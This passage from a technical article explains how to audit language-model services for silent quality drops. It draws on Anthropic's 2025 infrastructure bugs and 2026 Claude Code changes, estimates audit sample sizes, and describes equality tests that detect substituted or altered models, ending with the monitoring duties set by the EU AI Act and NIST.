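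InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three bugs: a routing error that affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, a server misconfiguration that corrupted output, and a compiler fault. Anthropic ran Claude on three kinds of hardware, and each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms, so user complaints did not point to a single cause.

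Anthropic's existing evaluations missed the decline. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company as saying this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Grading only the final answer would miss such mistakes, so an audit should also grade intermediate steps. Privacy controls also slowed the diagnosis by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. An audit avoids this problem because the auditor writes all the prompts.

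An audit's chance of catching the routing error early would have depended on how many requests the error affected. Suppose an affected request passes 40% of the time instead of 80%. If the error affects 16% of requests, the pass rate falls by 6.4 points, and the audit would need about 680 tasks per period to detect it. If it affects 1%, the pass rate falls by 0.4 points, and the audit would need about 160,000 tasks per period.

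Counting a rare symptom can be much more sensitive than measuring average quality. The Codex team found a bug that made the model switch languages mid-answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Suppose 0.25% of responses have this fault after some date, and practically none do before it. Five faulty responses, all from the later period, give a one-sided p-value of 1/32, or 0.031. About 2,700 responses from each period give an 80% chance of finding at least five. Detecting the same bug through the pass rate would take about 630,000 responses per period, even if every faulty response failed. The auditor has to choose the symptom in advance or repeat the choice on every redraw.

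A second series of problems, in spring 2026, affected Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes. On 4 March, the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks. A message in the product explained this change, so it was not silent, but most users kept the new default and many felt that the agent had become less intelligent.

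On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a change meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user resumed a session after more than an hour. A bug made the deletion repeat at every later turn, so the agent lost its record of why it had made its earlier choices. Code reviews and automated tests did not catch the bug, and the company took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop.

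None of these changes affected the programming interface (API) that other software uses to access Claude, so an audit that sent its prompts through the API would have missed them. InfoQ (2026) adds that Anthropic's staff were using different builds of Claude Code from the public. An audit has to use the same build and default settings as customers, and include the situations in which they use the product.

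| Change | Dates | What could have revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Routing error, Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 4 September 2025 | A randomized audit, at least near the peak |
| Corrupted output, three Claude models | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Counts of malformed responses on each hardware platform |
| Compiler fault, Haiku 3.5 | Almost two weeks in 2025 | The same prompts on each hardware platform |
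| Lower default effort, Claude Code | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | An audit of the public build with default settings |
| Deleted reasoning, Claude Code | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Audit sessions with a break of more than an hour |
| Instruction to be brief, Claude Code | 16 to 20 April 2026 | Thousands of coding tasks within four days, or a comparison before release |

The last problem would have been the hardest for a customer to catch, because Anthropic removed the instruction after four days. A provider can run the comparison before release by assigning tasks at random to the old and new instructions. It can also run the comparison during a gradual rollout, which Anthropic now plans for any change that might reduce the model's intelligence. If the provider assigns each user to a version at random, it can run an exact test on live traffic by redrawing one version label per user.

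According to InfoQ, an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files from real work, containing 234,760 tool calls, and found that the agent had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing files first. Anthropic's account closely fits the reported symptoms but doesn't confirm every claim. On its own, such a shift could also arise if the later sessions involved different tasks. A CRT could check this by redrawing one date for each session, given its type of task.

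### Comparing whole responses

An auditor can also compare the text of responses without grading them. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test of whether a provider serves the model it claims to. The auditor sends prompts from the same pool to the provider and to a trusted copy of the model. For each pair of responses to the same prompt, the auditor measures similarity by counting the positions at which both have the same character or token (a word or piece of a word). The test statistic adds the average similarity within one source to that within the other, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the sources. It tends to be large when the sources respond differently.

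The null hypothesis is that both sources have the same joint distribution of prompts and responses. Because the prompts come from the same pool, this is H₀ with R as the source. The auditor can get a p-value by shuffling responses between the sources, which amounts to a randomization test with a constant drift model. The auditor can also draw new responses from the trusted copy, which amounts to redrawing outcomes from a known p(Y | X). The trusted sample can also be the same provider's earlier responses, in which case R is the date and the auditor is testing for outcome change.

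Gao and colleagues simulated the test at the 5% significance level, using 25 prompts, about 10 responses per prompt and 50 tokens per response. Its median power was 77.4% against models with added watermarks or lower numerical precision, which makes a model cheaper to run, but it had much less power against a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit precision. It detected extra training on 1,000 examples more than half the time. In a harder setting that compared characters instead of tokens, it detected every substitution of one model for another, except within the Llama family, where its power was about 75% for some pairs.

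Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial endpoints (points of access to a model) at nine companies in summer 2024. The companies claimed that each endpoint served one of four Llama models from Meta. The test flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of the model. It flagged 11 of the 31, and each audit cost less than a dollar. At the 1% level, fewer than one flag would be expected by chance. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, did. Liang co-founded Together AI, an audited company whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this connection and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

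These roughly 250 responses per source can reveal changes that a pass rate would miss even with thousands of responses, because the text contains much more information than a pass or fail. But a change in the responses does not necessarily make them worse. On coding tasks, differences in the text explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences between providers. The Codex team found that its service had started adding two newlines around the description of the model's tools, and concluded that this did not affect performance. A test of whole responses might still flag such a change, so an auditor who cares about quality should follow an alarm with a comparison of graded responses.

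*DiFR* (2025) describes a related method by Zhu and colleagues, the rank-based uniformity test. For each prompt, the auditor gets one response from the provider and typically 100 from a trusted copy, and uses the trusted copy's probabilities to rank the provider's response among the others. If both sources have the same distribution given the prompt, all ranks are equally likely. The test is very close to the Pearson chi-squared CRT of Javanmard and Mehrabi, except that it redraws the outcome. The auditor can do this, even though p(Y | X) is usually unknown, by running the trusted model.

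Comparing the service with the published model requires the model's weights, which customers of closed models like Claude don't have. It also tests a different null hypothesis than a comparison with an earlier sample from the provider. A provider that has served a low-precision version since launch would fail, although its service has never changed. *DiFR* proposes a stricter check in which the provider and auditor share a sampling seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. This makes the expected output almost deterministic, so the auditor can check the computation itself instead of comparing distributions.

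Both equality tests apply model-X logic to controlled audits, where the auditor knows either how the prompts were assigned or how the trusted model responds. Neither test redraws dates for user traffic from an estimated drift model, and the investigations at Anthropic and OpenAI didn't either. When Huang and colleagues tried MEND on real data, they used hospital records. None of this work therefore shows how well a CRT would perform on live prompts, where overlap is poor and the drift model has to be learned from text.

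### Monitoring duties

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime. Providers must use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. The article usually wouldn't apply to a general coding assistant.

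In the United States, the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends that organizations monitor how AI systems behave in production, and that their plans cover user feedback, incident response and change management. Neither text prescribes a statistical test or a false alarm rate, so providers must decide for themselves how small a drop their monitoring should be able to detect.
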